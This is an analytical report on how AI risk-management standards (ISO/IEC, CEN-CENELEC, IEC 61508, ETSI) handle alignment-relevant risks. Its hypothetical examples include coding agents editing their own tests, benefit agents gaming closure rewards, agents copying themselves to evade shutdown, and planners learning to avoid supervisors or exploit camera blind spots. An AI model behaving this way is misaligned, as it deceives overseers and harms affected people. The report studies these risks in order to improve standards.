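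The most useful binding clause for an assessor is the one on measurement. It requires the company to determine methods of monitoring and evaluation, "as applicable, to ensure valid results", and a note confirms that "performance" includes results achieved by using AI systems. A pass rate that the agent can alter is not a valid result. However, this is a general clause from the shared structure, the kind a quality auditor uses to check whether scales have been calibrated. An assessor who had never heard of reward hacking would be unlikely to use it to challenge a 93 per cent pass rate.

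The company has other chances to notice reward hacking. Annex B recommends identifying how different metrics depend on one another, and an engineer who compared the pass rate with the number of changes to test files would soon find the problem. Customers can report bugs that were supposed to be fixed, since Annex A includes a control on reporting adverse impacts. An employee who spots the edits can use the channel for concerns, which according to Annex B should protect people from reprisals. Any of these can lead the company to add reward hacking to its risk register, the list of risks it has identified, but only after somebody has seen it or thought of it. An assessor could fail a company for having no risk assessment, but would find it much harder to fail one because its assessment omits reward hacking.

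SC 42's advice to assess systems in realistic conditions is more useful for dealing with test awareness than anything in ETSI's baseline standard. SC 42 gives this advice so that results will be useful and relevant, but realistic tests are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. The advice is again only a recommendation, and it doesn't cover checking whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested.

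### The objection from the Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre has a different complaint, that international AI standards tend to protect organisations' objectives and not individuals. Its 2024 brief cites *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), which has some of the same authors and came out seven months before ISO/IEC 42001. The brief extends the criticism to 42001, which it calls "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act", but accepts that some of the standard's clauses are useful.

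The European Commission's webinar slides, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), list the misalignments between the Act and ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001. The two standards define risk differently from the Act, which counts only possible harm as risk. They also focus on organisations more than products, contain more guidance than requirements, and leave some of the Act's technical requirements uncovered.

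If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects older applicants but fills every vacancy on time, and nobody sues, the employer has met its objectives. A risk manager who looks only at deviations from those objectives may never record the harm to the rejected applicants.

SC 42's defenders can answer that ISO/IEC 42001 covers more than the employer's objectives. Its risk assessment must cover consequences for "the organization, individuals and societies". The organisation must carry out a separate AI system impact assessment covering individuals, groups and societies. Annex B recommends considering effects on people's life opportunities, physical or psychological well-being, and human rights. The employer would therefore have to examine how the tool affects applicants.

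*Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) expands this into a full guidance document. It includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits and has headings on unintended uses and AI system failures. SC 42 seems to have deliberately kept the assessment focused on people. When a commenter in India proposed adding effects on the organisation to the definition in 42001, the national committee agreed with the reasoning but noted that SC 42 had rejected similar comments on 42005, according to a Bureau of Indian Standards document.

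The impact assessment also gives ISO/IEC 42001 an advantage over ETSI's method, which could not score the video recommender. Under 42001, an assessor could fail a company that had never examined the consequences for its viewers. The impact assessment must cover the effects of a system's "deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse", and keeping people up late is an effect of the intended use. An agent that copies itself to another server is harder to cover, because "misuse" suggests misuse by a person. The company would have to treat the agent's behaviour as an effect of deployment, the broadest of the three terms.

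The reply is good on the scope of the assessment, but it doesn't settle who decides what to do about the findings. The organisation must "consider" the results of the impact assessment, but it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its own management approves whatever risk remains. A video company could document that its recommender makes viewers lose sleep, accept this, and still conform. On this point, the Joint Research Centre's objection still largely holds.

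Meeting the objection would not necessarily help with reward hacking, though. The Joint Research Centre is concerned with who suffers the harm, whereas alignment researchers are also concerned with what causes it. When a coding agent edits its tests, the company that relies on the code is usually harmed first, so a standard built around the company's objectives gives it a good reason to look for the problem. Such a standard doesn't give the recommender's company the same reason, because that company profits from the flaw.

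European standards-makers drafted their own risk management standard without waiting for SC 42 to change its approach. Schuett had expected the European standards to resemble ISO/IEC 23894, because standards bodies usually aim for compatibility, though he added that there was no guarantee. Instead, a proposal posted online by BSI, the British standards body, called for a new European standard to fill the gaps between the ISO/IEC documents and the Act's article on risk management. The draft that followed, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", according to its scope.

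### Risks unknown when the text was written

A second defence of SC 42's approach, probably the better one for alignment-relevant risks, is that a fixed list of AI risks goes out of date, while an open-ended process can take in new ones. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends looking for "previously unknown risks" as part of continual improvement and keeping up with new research findings. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to repeat their risk assessments at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur, and it lets them add controls that are not listed in any annex. A company that reads about a new form of reward hacking can therefore add it to its risk register without waiting years for a committee to agree on a text.

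How well an open-ended process works depends on who runs it. An AI laboratory with its own alignment researchers will know what to add, but a hospital that buys an agent to manage its appointments probably won't, and it will find no reminder in Annex C. The process therefore does least for the organisations that most need a list of risks. SC 42 could keep the process open and still add two or three lines to Annex C, which is explicitly not exhaustive.

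The Joint Research Centre noted in 2024 that existing international standards did not address many modern AI systems, such as those based on generative AI. In September of that year, SC 42 was asking national bodies whether they would support a ballot on a project called "Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems", according to a Bureau of Indian Standards paper. The hospital could learn about reward hacking from such a document, but because it would only be guidance, the hospital would not have to act on it.

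ISO/IEC 42005, from May 2025, has no heading on agents. CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard "without any modification" on 13 March 2026, so a company that adopts the European edition to manage its AI agents is using a text from December 2023.

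## Harm: CEN-CENELEC and the product used for its intended purpose

Product safety engineers define risk by the harm a product might do to people. A lawnmower that throws up stones can blind a passer-by, so it is a risk even if nobody has tampered with it and it sells better than planned. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is meant for all committees that deal with safety, defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be.

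This definition of risk counts only bad outcomes, whereas ISO 31000 also counts good ones. The word "combination" leaves open how to combine probability and severity. An engineer can multiply them, but many use a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other, because multiplication can make a thousand bruises look equal to one death. The probability depends partly on people's exposure to the danger and their chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. A passer-by can hear a mower and step back, but people usually get no warning that an AI agent is about to close their benefit claim.

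The AI Act uses the same definition. The Act belongs to the New Legislative Framework, a family of laws that also covers machinery, toys and medical devices. The European Commission counted 26 laws in this family in its 2024 webinar slides. Under these laws, manufacturers must show that their products comply before selling them. The Joint Research Centre therefore suggested product safety standards as a reference for managing AI risk, though it noted that fundamental rights would be a new element.

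The slides also list risks that the Act requires providers to consider: biased data, harm to children and other vulnerable groups, users who rely too much on a system's output, feedback loops in systems that keep learning, and cyberattacks. The list does not include systems that pursue the wrong goal.

### A draft modelled on medical devices

JTC 21's contribution is prEN 18228, a 71-page draft that CEN-CENELEC published as *AI Risk Management* (2026). It is based on "product-safety-focused risk management" and excludes risks to organisations. It covers ISO 31000 in one page of an informative annex.

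Much of the draft comes from medical device standards. JTC 21 took the term "risk management file", meaning the records that risk management produces, from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The draft's definitions of risk management and severity come from ISO/IEC Guide 63, which advises committees on safety in medical device standards. Even its definition of informed consent comes from a standard on clinical trials of devices, with "clinical investigation" changed to "real-world conditions testing".

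The AI draft and ISO 14971 are even closer in structure. Both go from risk analysis to risk evaluation, risk control, overall residual risk (what remains after all the precautions), a review and the collection of information after sale, under nearly the same headings. JTC 21 added clauses on testing and on criteria for acceptable risk. No heading in the AI draft corresponds to ISO 14971's clause on weighing a device's medical benefits against a risk that its maker cannot reduce further.

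Hovestadt's *Risk Management in Medical Devices and Artificial Intelligence* traces ISO 14971 to a European standard, EN 1441, which its drafters developed together with the EU's medical device directives of the 1990s. Those directives required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", a phrase that reappears in the AI Act and in prEN 18228. JTC 21's home field therefore developed alongside European law, which makes it hard to tell whether a given idea came from the engineers or the lawmakers.

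An earlier version of the draft, which iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* still shows in Slovenian, had a wider scope that covered effects on individuals, organisations, the market and society. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described the draft similarly in February but noted that a revised scope was awaiting approval. By May, the scope no longer included markets and society. This could weaken the treatment of loss of control, whose victims may have no connection with the provider or its customers. But JTC 21 kept "groups of persons" in its definition of harm, so the change may matter less than it seems.

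The draft is not yet a standard. According to ETUC, JTC 21 finalised it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before consulting the public. The public enquiry began on 7 May 2026 and was due to close at the end of July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. A German consultation on the same draft, announced in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran from 11 September to 11 November. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the enquiry's result. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date, about eight months before the first obligations for high-risk systems apply.

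The wording could still change a lot. EN 18286, the companion standard on quality management, failed its own enquiry vote and received 1,288 comments, though Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed it as published by July.

### From hazard to harm

Under the draft, providers have to trace how a hazard leads to a hazardous situation and then to harm. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". A hazardous situation is one that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. JTC 21 places the risk scenario between the two. This scenario seems to correspond to what ISO 14971 calls a sequence of events.

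Suppose a company sells a city an AI agent that handles housing benefit claims. In training, the company rewarded the agent for every claim it closed. The table compares this agent with an infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein.

| Link | Infusion pump | Benefit claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A drug that is dangerous in high doses | A reward that counts every closed claim as a success |
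| Risk scenario | A nurse types 50 instead of 5, and the pump accepts it | A tenant's payslip arrives late, and the agent marks the claim as withdrawn |
| Hazardous situation | The pump feeds a patient ten times the right dose | A tenant with a valid claim no longer has an open case |
| Harm | The patient's breathing stops | The tenant loses the benefit and falls behind on the rent |

This chain doesn't require an attacker, hostile intent or a broken part. Security fits as a special case, because JTC 21 notes that cyber threats can be or cause hazards. A misspecified objective, which had no natural place in ETSI's method, also fits because a bad reward is a potential source of harm.

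JTC 21 defines harm more restrictively. According to the text on iTeh Standards, it started from the definition in Guide 51 and made two changes. It added interference with fundamental rights, and it removed damage to property and the environment. Such damage now counts only when it can lead to injury or to interference with rights.

The addition matters for the claims agent because a lost benefit payment is not an injury. An engineer using the older definition might have had nothing to record until a tenant fell ill. With the addition, the lost payment could itself count as harm, since EU law recognises a right to social and housing assistance and JTC 21 says explicitly that interference with a right can be economic.

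The removal affects the coding agent that edits its own tests. If the faulty software only costs the customer money, the draft probably doesn't count the loss as harm. ISO/IEC 42001 gives the company a reason to look for this behaviour, but a product safety assessor can ignore it unless somebody's health or rights are at stake.

### The claims agent in three analyses

The city gives the agent 20,000 claims in a year, and the agent wrongly closes 0.5 per cent of them:

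20,000 × 0.005 = 100 people harmed.

The city had also set a target of closing 90 per cent of claims within ten days, and the agent closes 96 per cent.

A security analyst finds no attacker, because nobody broke into the system or poisoned its training data, and the agent used only the permissions it had. ETSI's method gives no score unless the analyst thinks to list the agent itself as a threat agent.

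A risk manager who looks at the city's objectives sees a target exceeded by six percentage points. The wrongful closures barely affect this figure, since without those 100 claims the agent would still have closed 19,100 in time, or 95.5 per cent. If it made no other mistakes, its accuracy is 99.5 per cent, which also looks good. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 might reveal the harm to the 100 people, but management would then decide whether to accept it.

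A product safety engineer has to record the harm, which occurs in 5 of every 1,000 claims. Suppose the provider rates loss of essential income 4 on a five-point severity scale, and its criteria allow harms of that severity in at most 1 of every 1,000 claims. The risk is then unacceptable, no matter how many claims the agent closes on time.

The Act requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as is technically feasible, for example by penalising wrongful closures when training the system. Protective measures come next, followed by information and training for the organisations that use the system. If the provider leaves the reward unchanged and has a clerk check every closure, and the clerk catches 90 per cent of the errors, 10 people still lose their benefit, or 1 in 2,000, which meets the provider's criterion.

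An overall risk figure can hide a much higher risk to one group. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants send their documents by post, and 80 of the 100 wrongful closures fall on them because their papers arrive late. Their risk is 8 per cent, against about 0.1 per cent for everyone else and 0.5 per cent overall. Such applicants fit a category in JTC 21's notes on vulnerable groups, which include people who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood. An engineer who calculates the risk separately for them would find the problem.

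However, a provider can record the harm and still misidentify the hazard that caused it, which can lead to a remedy that works only temporarily. For example, the provider could write "classification error" in its file and retrain the agent on more examples with the same reward. The agent might then stop marking claims as withdrawn and start closing them as duplicates, because that also raises its score.

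### Who decides which risks are acceptable

The provider chose the limit of 1 in 1,000. CEN-CENELEC requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". JTC 21 adapted that sentence almost word for word from the scope of ISO 14971. If the provider had chosen 1 in 100, it could have sold the agent unchanged, and 100 people would have lost their benefit within that limit.

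Providers are not supposed to set the criteria for acceptable risk arbitrarily. JTC 21 keeps Guide 51's definition of acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". The provider's management needs a policy for setting the criteria, and separate clauses cover individual residual risks and the overall residual risk. A note recommends consultation to take different views into account. If asking the people concerned is impractical, the provider could consult "proxies" such as advocacy groups or ombudspersons.

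Leaving the number open is defensible because the same standard has to serve recruitment tools, exam software and border control systems, and no single limit would suit all of them. Makers of medical devices have long set their own criteria, but they can draw on decades of clinical experience, and doctors broadly agree about what makes an injury serious. A company that sells benefit agents has much less to guide it in deciding what society accepts, and it has a commercial interest in a lenient answer.

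The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* records a complaint by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory about the Commission's role in how European AI standards are made. prEN 18228 would move much of the decision further from public institutions by leaving it to the provider.

Fundamental rights make the criteria harder to set. JTC 21 defines interference as an "impairment of the protection provided" and says that it requires no detriment. A stranger who reads somebody's personal files without consent interferes with that person's privacy, even if nothing follows from it and the victim never finds out. This definition fits misbehaving AI agents rather well. An agent that searched applicants' private messages to settle their claims faster would have caused harm in this sense, even if it decided every claim correctly.

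It is less clear how to place the violation of a right on a grid of probability and severity. JTC 21 distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which allow interference under certain conditions. The prohibition of torture is absolute, so a low probability can't make a violation permissible. Privacy is qualified, but lawyers judge an interference by whether it has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate, which they can't determine by counting cases.

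JTC 21 also distinguishes the rights that only states must protect from those that bind private companies. The right to housing assistance may well fall mainly on the state, but the provider still can't leave it to the city, because the definition of harm covers interference with fundamental rights in general.

Annex C deals with these difficulties, covering how legal protection varies between rights and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences. But the annex is informative, so a provider can follow the binding clauses and still apply an ordinary engineering scale to rights. JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report on fundamental rights impact assessment, which won't be binding either.

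### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Product safety engineers cannot judge a product without knowing what it is for. A written purpose also helps with alignment-relevant risks, because an assessor can compare it with the system's behaviour. ETSI's baseline standard provides no such statement.

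JTC 21 also adopts the Act's definition of performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. If the claims agent's instructions state that it decides claims correctly and promptly, its 96 per cent figure measures only speed, which is one part of its performance. Under this definition, a system that reward hacks performs poorly even though its score is high. The definition is a better starting point for an assessor than anything in ISO/IEC 42001.

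The provider writes the intended purpose, so it can write a bad one. If the instructions say only that the agent "closes open claims quickly", an agent that causes harm by doing this is still working as intended. The provider still has to deal with the harm, because product safety engineers examine intended use first. The same reasoning would cover a video recommender that keeps viewers from sleeping while working just as its makers advertised. However, the Act's list of high-risk systems doesn't include video recommenders, so the provider would have no legal duty under these rules to do the analysis.

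The Act's definition of an AI system, which JTC 21 copied, refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". A recital adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. EU lawmakers thus described the gap that alignment researchers worry about, and an assessor could cite the recital when asking a provider to look for it. But no heading in prEN 18228 mentions a system's objectives. Annex A gives about five pages of example hazards, but it too is informative, so leaving an example out of the analysis would not in itself breach the standard.

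The concept of intended purpose fits a claims agent better than a general assistant. A purpose such as "help with office work" rules out very little, so an assessor has little to compare the assistant's behaviour with. The Joint Research Centre expects the standards to cover high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model as a component. They would therefore cover a claims agent built on a large language model, but the agent's provider may know little about how another company trained the model and what behaviour that company rewarded.

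Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour "or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". The part about human behaviour covers few alignment-relevant risks. It covers a clerk who uses the claims agent to judge asylum applications, but not an agent that closes a valid claim on its own initiative, because no one has misused the agent.

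The second part is more promising. Suppose the city also buys a document-checking agent from a different company, which rewarded it for quick answers. The new agent starts reporting blurred scans as missing documents, and the claims agent closes the files. Neither provider intended this, and no person behaved badly. Because cities now connect agents in this way, both providers could reasonably have foreseen the problem, and an assessor could fault them for not considering it. But the drafters seem to have thought mainly about people. Both notes to the definition explain human behavior, and a "user" must be a human being, so an agent that operates another agent is not a user.

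Behaviour that is neither intended use nor misuse is harder to classify. Suppose the claims agent copies itself to another server, keeps working there after the city switches it off, and sends false notices to tenants elsewhere. JTC 21 defines people as "affected" if the system has an adverse impact on them when somebody uses it for its intended purpose or foreseeably misuses it. Read strictly, this excludes the tenants, because nobody is using the agent any more. The definition probably does cover them, since the trouble began during intended use and the definitions of hazard and harm aren't limited to intended use and foreseeable misuse, but a provider's lawyer could argue for the strict reading.

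### Use before release

Product law applies mainly when a product reaches a customer. JTC 21 follows the Act and defines "placing on the market" as the first time a provider makes a system available on the EU market. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, or for the provider's own use, for its intended purpose. This covers a company that builds a claims agent and uses it only for its own tenants.

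The Act generally does not cover a company that is still training or testing an agent, because it exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Like ETSI's exemption for academic research, this makes sense for an infusion pump on a laboratory bench but less sense for an agent that can escape from its test environment.

JTC 21's process covers the whole life cycle, including every stage before release, and the Joint Research Centre wants providers to start identifying risks when they first conceive of a system. A careful provider would record the escape in its risk management file and deal with the cause. But JTC 21 describes safety as protection from harm "from the use of the AI system", and an agent in training is not yet in use. If the company abandons the agent after the escape, there is no product to assess, and no assessor is likely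 to see the file.

Defenders of the draft can fairly say that it was never meant to govern laboratories, and that the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked for standards on risks from high-risk systems "in view of their intended purpose", so JTC 21 had little room to cover an agent without a product. But loss of control during development still falls outside the draft, whatever the committee's members think of the danger.

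### Testing and the state of the art

Before release, the provider of the claims agent has to test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Suppose it tries the agent on 500 past claims. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent and independent errors, the chance of seeing no wrongful closure at all is

0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 per cent. The provider would need 598 claims for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. This is an ordinary problem of sample size, and engineers know how to solve it. Test awareness is different, because if the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, even a million test claims may reveal nothing.

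The draft's most useful answer is testing in real-world conditions, which means a temporary trial in the intended setting rather than in a laboratory or simulation. The agent has fewer clues there that it is being watched. JTC 21 has a separate clause on such trials, but the Act only permits them and does not generally require them. A trial on real people also exposes them to the risk that the provider is trying to measure.

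How much more the provider must do depends partly on the state of the art, which it must consider when judging whether its system is fit for the market. CEN-CENELEC defines this as the developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings, and adds in a note that it does not necessarily include "the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". This is sensible for a pump maker, because hospitals shouldn't have to depend on an unproven sensor. But many methods for detecting test awareness, such as examining a model's internal states for signs that it recognises an evaluation, are still mostly research. A provider can probably leave them out and still claim to follow good practice.

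The note limits what a provider must do about a risk more than which risks the provider must consider. The Act requires providers to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", and researchers have documented reward hacking and test awareness widely enough that a provider of AI agents can hardly call them unforeseeable. On this reading, the provider must list both risks even if it has no proven remedy, estimate what remains, and keep the agent off the market if the residual risk exceeds its own criteria. An assessor who knew the research could fail a provider for leaving reward hacking out of its analysis, provided that somebody's health or rights were at stake. Without that knowledge, the assessor would have to rely on the provider's list.

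The state-of-the-art rule also works unevenly for AI. The Joint Research Centre observes that many AI techniques move from research laboratories to products very quickly. A provider can therefore sell an agent trained with a method that researchers published last spring, while treating a test for that method's side effects, published the same month, as too experimental to use.

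## Failure: functional safety and the missing specification

Product safety engineers first try to design a danger out of a machine. Functional safety engineers work on the danger that remains, by adding equipment that steps in when the machine is about to hurt somebody. Their main worry is that this equipment will fail, which they define as not doing what its requirements specify. This definition works well for relays and hand-written software. It is harder to apply to a trained model, because often nobody has written down what the model is required to do.

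### What counts as a failure

The field's general standard, IEC 61508, calls the machine the "equipment under control". A control system runs the machine, and a separate *safety function* brings it to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazardous event threatens. SC 42's January 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (reprinted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), gives the example of a warehouse robot. The hazardous event is a collision with a worker, the safety function is a protective stop when someone gets too close, and the safe state is standing still.

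*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides for an ISO/IEC workshop, gives the definition of failure used in functional safety. A unit fails when it can no longer provide a required function, or when it operates "in any way other than as required". Random hardware failures come from wear and chance, as when a relay contact welds shut. Systematic failures, which include software failures, have a definite cause in how people designed, built or documented the system, so they recur under the same conditions until somebody changes the design or procedure that caused them.

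IEC 61508 sets a range of tolerable failure rates for each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs). The ranges below apply to functions that work continuously or often.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

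Engineers can calculate failure rates for relays and chips from the records of many identical parts, but they have no comparable way to calculate how often a programmer will misread a requirement. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes working methods against systematic failures, such as design reviews and coding rules, and recommends more rigorous ones at higher safety integrity levels. A wrong objective is a systematic fault, so a hardware failure rate gives no information about it.

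Functional safety depends on a correct specification. Engineers analyse the hazards, derive safety requirements from them, allocate these to parts of the system and check the finished parts against the requirements. IEC 61508 counts mistakes in requirements among the causes of systematic failure, but the method assumes that somebody can find and correct them, then use the corrected requirements to tell right behaviour from wrong.

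Suppose the robot's route planner earns a reward for every delivery and learns to pass close behind workers because this saves time. If no requirement forbids it, the planner has not failed. Functional safety engineers can still deal with it, because they already treat a control system as a possible source of danger. Every close pass is a demand on the protective stop, and

dangerous events per year = demands per year × probability that the stop fails.

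If the stop fails once in 1,000 demands, 10 demands a year lead to a dangerous event about once a century. If the planner's shortcuts raise that to 1,000 demands a year, a dangerous event happens once a year on average. The engineers don't have to know why the planner takes the shortcuts, but ETSI's analysts have to name a threat agent before they can score a risk.

IEC 61508 counts only injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment as harm. A lost housing benefit is none of these, so the standard's safety functions and integrity levels don't apply to the benefit claims agent.

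### Training data in place of a specification

SC 42 acknowledges that this method is hard to apply to machine learning. In TR 5469 it explains that the choice of training data, together with any loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training), replaces a formal specification of how the system should behave. An engineer then has "no individual specification statements" to trace a particular behaviour to, which SC 42 calls a significant problem for verification and validation. One of its examples is a car that has to detect every pedestrian. The goal is easy to state, but it is hard to list everything that counts as a pedestrian, and a developer might forget a person in a wheelchair.

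The established methods are of limited help with AI. SC 42 reviewed the techniques in the software part of IEC 61508 and marked most of them as applicable to AI. But many of the techniques for program code, such as limits on pointers and recursion, suit the software libraries around a model much better than the model itself, because a neural network can learn the wrong thing even when its code has no errors.

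TR 5469 gives an example of a scheme that classifies AI in two ways. One is by usage level, which depends on how close the AI is to a safety function.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions | A network that judges distances for the protective stop |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without making decisions | A network that checks the stop's cameras for faults |
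| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions | A tool that generates the rules for stopping |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps to design a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The route planner, which affects how often the stop has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A stock-counting model in a sandbox |

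The technology class depends on how well engineers can assess the AI. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to reduce the risk enough, and developers can identify them. Nobody knows of such methods for Class III, and SC 42 had no solution for that class at any level from A1 to C. The scheme also allows a model to keep learning in use, but only at level D.

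Both of SC 42's worked examples, the robot's distance network and a car's camera network, fall into Class II. For the car, the problem analysed is how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. The methods listed are manual curation of the data and active learning, in which the model helps select new examples for people to label. These can improve a data set, but they can't reveal that the developers are training the model towards the wrong goal. A developer who needs approval also has a strong incentive to conclude that the available methods are good enough for Class II.

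Level D depends on segregation, such as SC 42's example of a sandbox. That is a sound basis for classifying a stock-counting model. But for an agent that can look for ways out of its sandbox, the classification is valid only while the sandbox contains it.

### Vague goals and reward hacking

TR 5469's clause on vague specifications warns that AI projects may begin with vague goals. Engineers define the safety function by reference to the specification, so a vague specification makes it hard even to define a tolerable level of safety. SC 42 suggests writing an extremely detailed specification, using training data that covers the whole environment, or doing both.

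A goal can be precise and still be misspecified. "Maximise deliveries per hour" is precise, but it leads the planner to cut behind workers. Adding detail helps only if somebody notices what the goal leaves out.

SC 42 comes closer to the alignment problem in a clause on learning from the environment, which explicitly names reward hacking. The clause warns that the solution an AI system finds through reward hacking may be mathematically better but dangerous in the real world. In its example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people learns to follow them with its sensors, and may miss critical events elsewhere. A later note adds that a model can finish training successfully without being a good product, and cites reward hacking as an example.

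None of the documents from ETSI, ISO/IEC or CEN-CENELEC in the earlier sections describes the problem so directly. This counts against the simple form of the home-field hypothesis, because reward hacking is foreign to functional safety. The vocabulary probably came from AI research. The next clause covers "safe exploration", and both terms are among the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that Schuett cites. SC 42, a committee of AI specialists, led the work in liaison with the engineers who maintain IEC 61508.

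SC 42's two remedies also resemble proposals in that paper. One is an independent system that checks the rewards the main system claims and learns to counter its attempts to game the reward. This is promising, but the main system may learn to get past the checker too. The other is to train the reward function beforehand, separately from the main system and "based solely on the desired outcome". That prevents the main system from tampering with the reward as it learns, but somebody still has to define the desired outcome correctly, which is the step that originally failed.

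The drafters seem not to have known quite where to put reward hacking. It appears under "issues related to environments", although the flaw in the camera example is in the reward. The chapter on testing then refers back to that clause as a form of drift, alongside changes in the data a system receives, and mentions retraining and updating as methods against drift. But retraining the robot's planner on fresh warehouse data with the same reward would teach it the same shortcuts.

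The clause on safe exploration covers danger during training, which ETSI's baseline standard and the AI Act largely leave out. An agent that learns by trial and error may try something unsafe. SC 42 applies this to software agents as well as robots, and warns about systems that explore at random while connected to a dangerous process.

TR 5469 has no heading on test awareness. It recommends a good deal of testing in simulation, where engineers can safely stage a near-collision, and suggests several ways to show that a simulator is realistic. One is to check that human observers can't tell its images from real ones, but a model may detect differences that people overlook.

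As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, so an assessor cannot fail a company for ignoring its passage on reward hacking. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that this matters less outside standards work, because courts and other organisations treat even informative documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice. A company whose robot injured a worker while optimising a badly designed reward might therefore find it hard to argue that nobody could have known of the risk.

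### Supervision

SC 42 recommends building a safe system around an unreliable model rather than only improving the model. A monitor can watch the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and switch to a simple back-up measure, such as cutting the power. Alternatively, a supervisor can confine the model to a range of safe actions, an arrangement engineers sometimes call a safety cage.

A fixed limit is often too crude for a moving machine, which doesn't respond instantly. Suppose the robot takes half a second to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, the distance it needs to stop is

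0.5v + v²/2 metres.

The machine needs 3 metres to stop from 2 metres per second and 1 metre to stop from 1 metre per second, so the supervisor should allow 2 metres per second when the nearest worker is 3 metres away, but only 1 metre per second when the worker is 1 metre away. Control theorists call the general technique a barrier function. It defines a set of safe states that the machine will not leave, even under the worst control input the designers have allowed for.

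The cage works whether the planner is hurrying because of a software bug or because of its reward. The engineers still need a specification, but it is easier to write because it only has to define what is dangerous. For a robot, that depends on distance and speed. A company can bar a coding agent from writing to the test files, much as ETSI's rule on permissions would. The benefit claims agent is much harder to cage, because a wrongful closure looks just like a rightful one until somebody examines the case. The city could require a clerk to approve every closure, but then it would lose most of the agent's speed. SC 42 notes the general problem that an AI system merely imitates its limiter if the limits are too tight.

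A planner can also learn to avoid triggering its supervisor. Each protective stop delays the robot, so a planner rewarded for deliveries has an incentive to prevent stops. It could do this by slowing down near people or by approaching them through the cameras' blind spot. If planners without this incentive take 2 per cent of their approaches through the blind spot, the engineers might reasonably accept the risk. If training raises the share to 40 per cent, the danger is twenty times as great, even though the cameras, the supervisor and the planner are all working as designed. SC 42 asks developers of monitors to consider which faults a monitor detects, how those faults appear in use, how well the monitor performs and what happens after detection. These are good questions, but they don't cover whether the supervised system has an incentive to avoid detection.

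### When copies share a fault

Functional safety engineers commonly guard against failure by installing a second or third unit. Suppose the robot has two distance networks, each of which misses a worker once in 100 encounters, and the robot stops if either of them sees the worker. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the worker once in 10,000 encounters. Engineers know that the mistakes are rarely independent, and they often estimate the share that has a common cause, β. With p as the chance that one network misses,

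P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If 10 per cent of the misses have a common cause (β = 0.1), both networks miss the worker about once in 925 encounters. If the networks are copies of one model and receive the same image, they make the same mistakes, so β is 1 and the second network does not reduce the number of misses.

Copies protect mainly against random hardware failures, such as a disturbance that flips a bit in one computer's memory. But SC 42 cites research showing that deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to such errors. Copies may also help a little if each has its own camera, since one camera may see a worker whom a shelf hides from another.

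TR 5469 therefore recommends combining redundancy with diversity in teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors or formulations of the problem. It also contains some evidence that this may not be enough. Inputs that attackers design to fool one network often fool others with a different architecture, and research on defences that use diverse models found that they do not always protect a system.

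For alignment-relevant risks, the most useful item on SC 42's list is probably a different formulation of the problem, because it could include a different reward. If two teams train separate planners to maximise deliveries, both planners may well cut behind workers. The same applies when a company uses a second copy of its coding agent to review the first one's work. If the model learned in training that only passing the tests matters, the reviewer may approve the edited tests.

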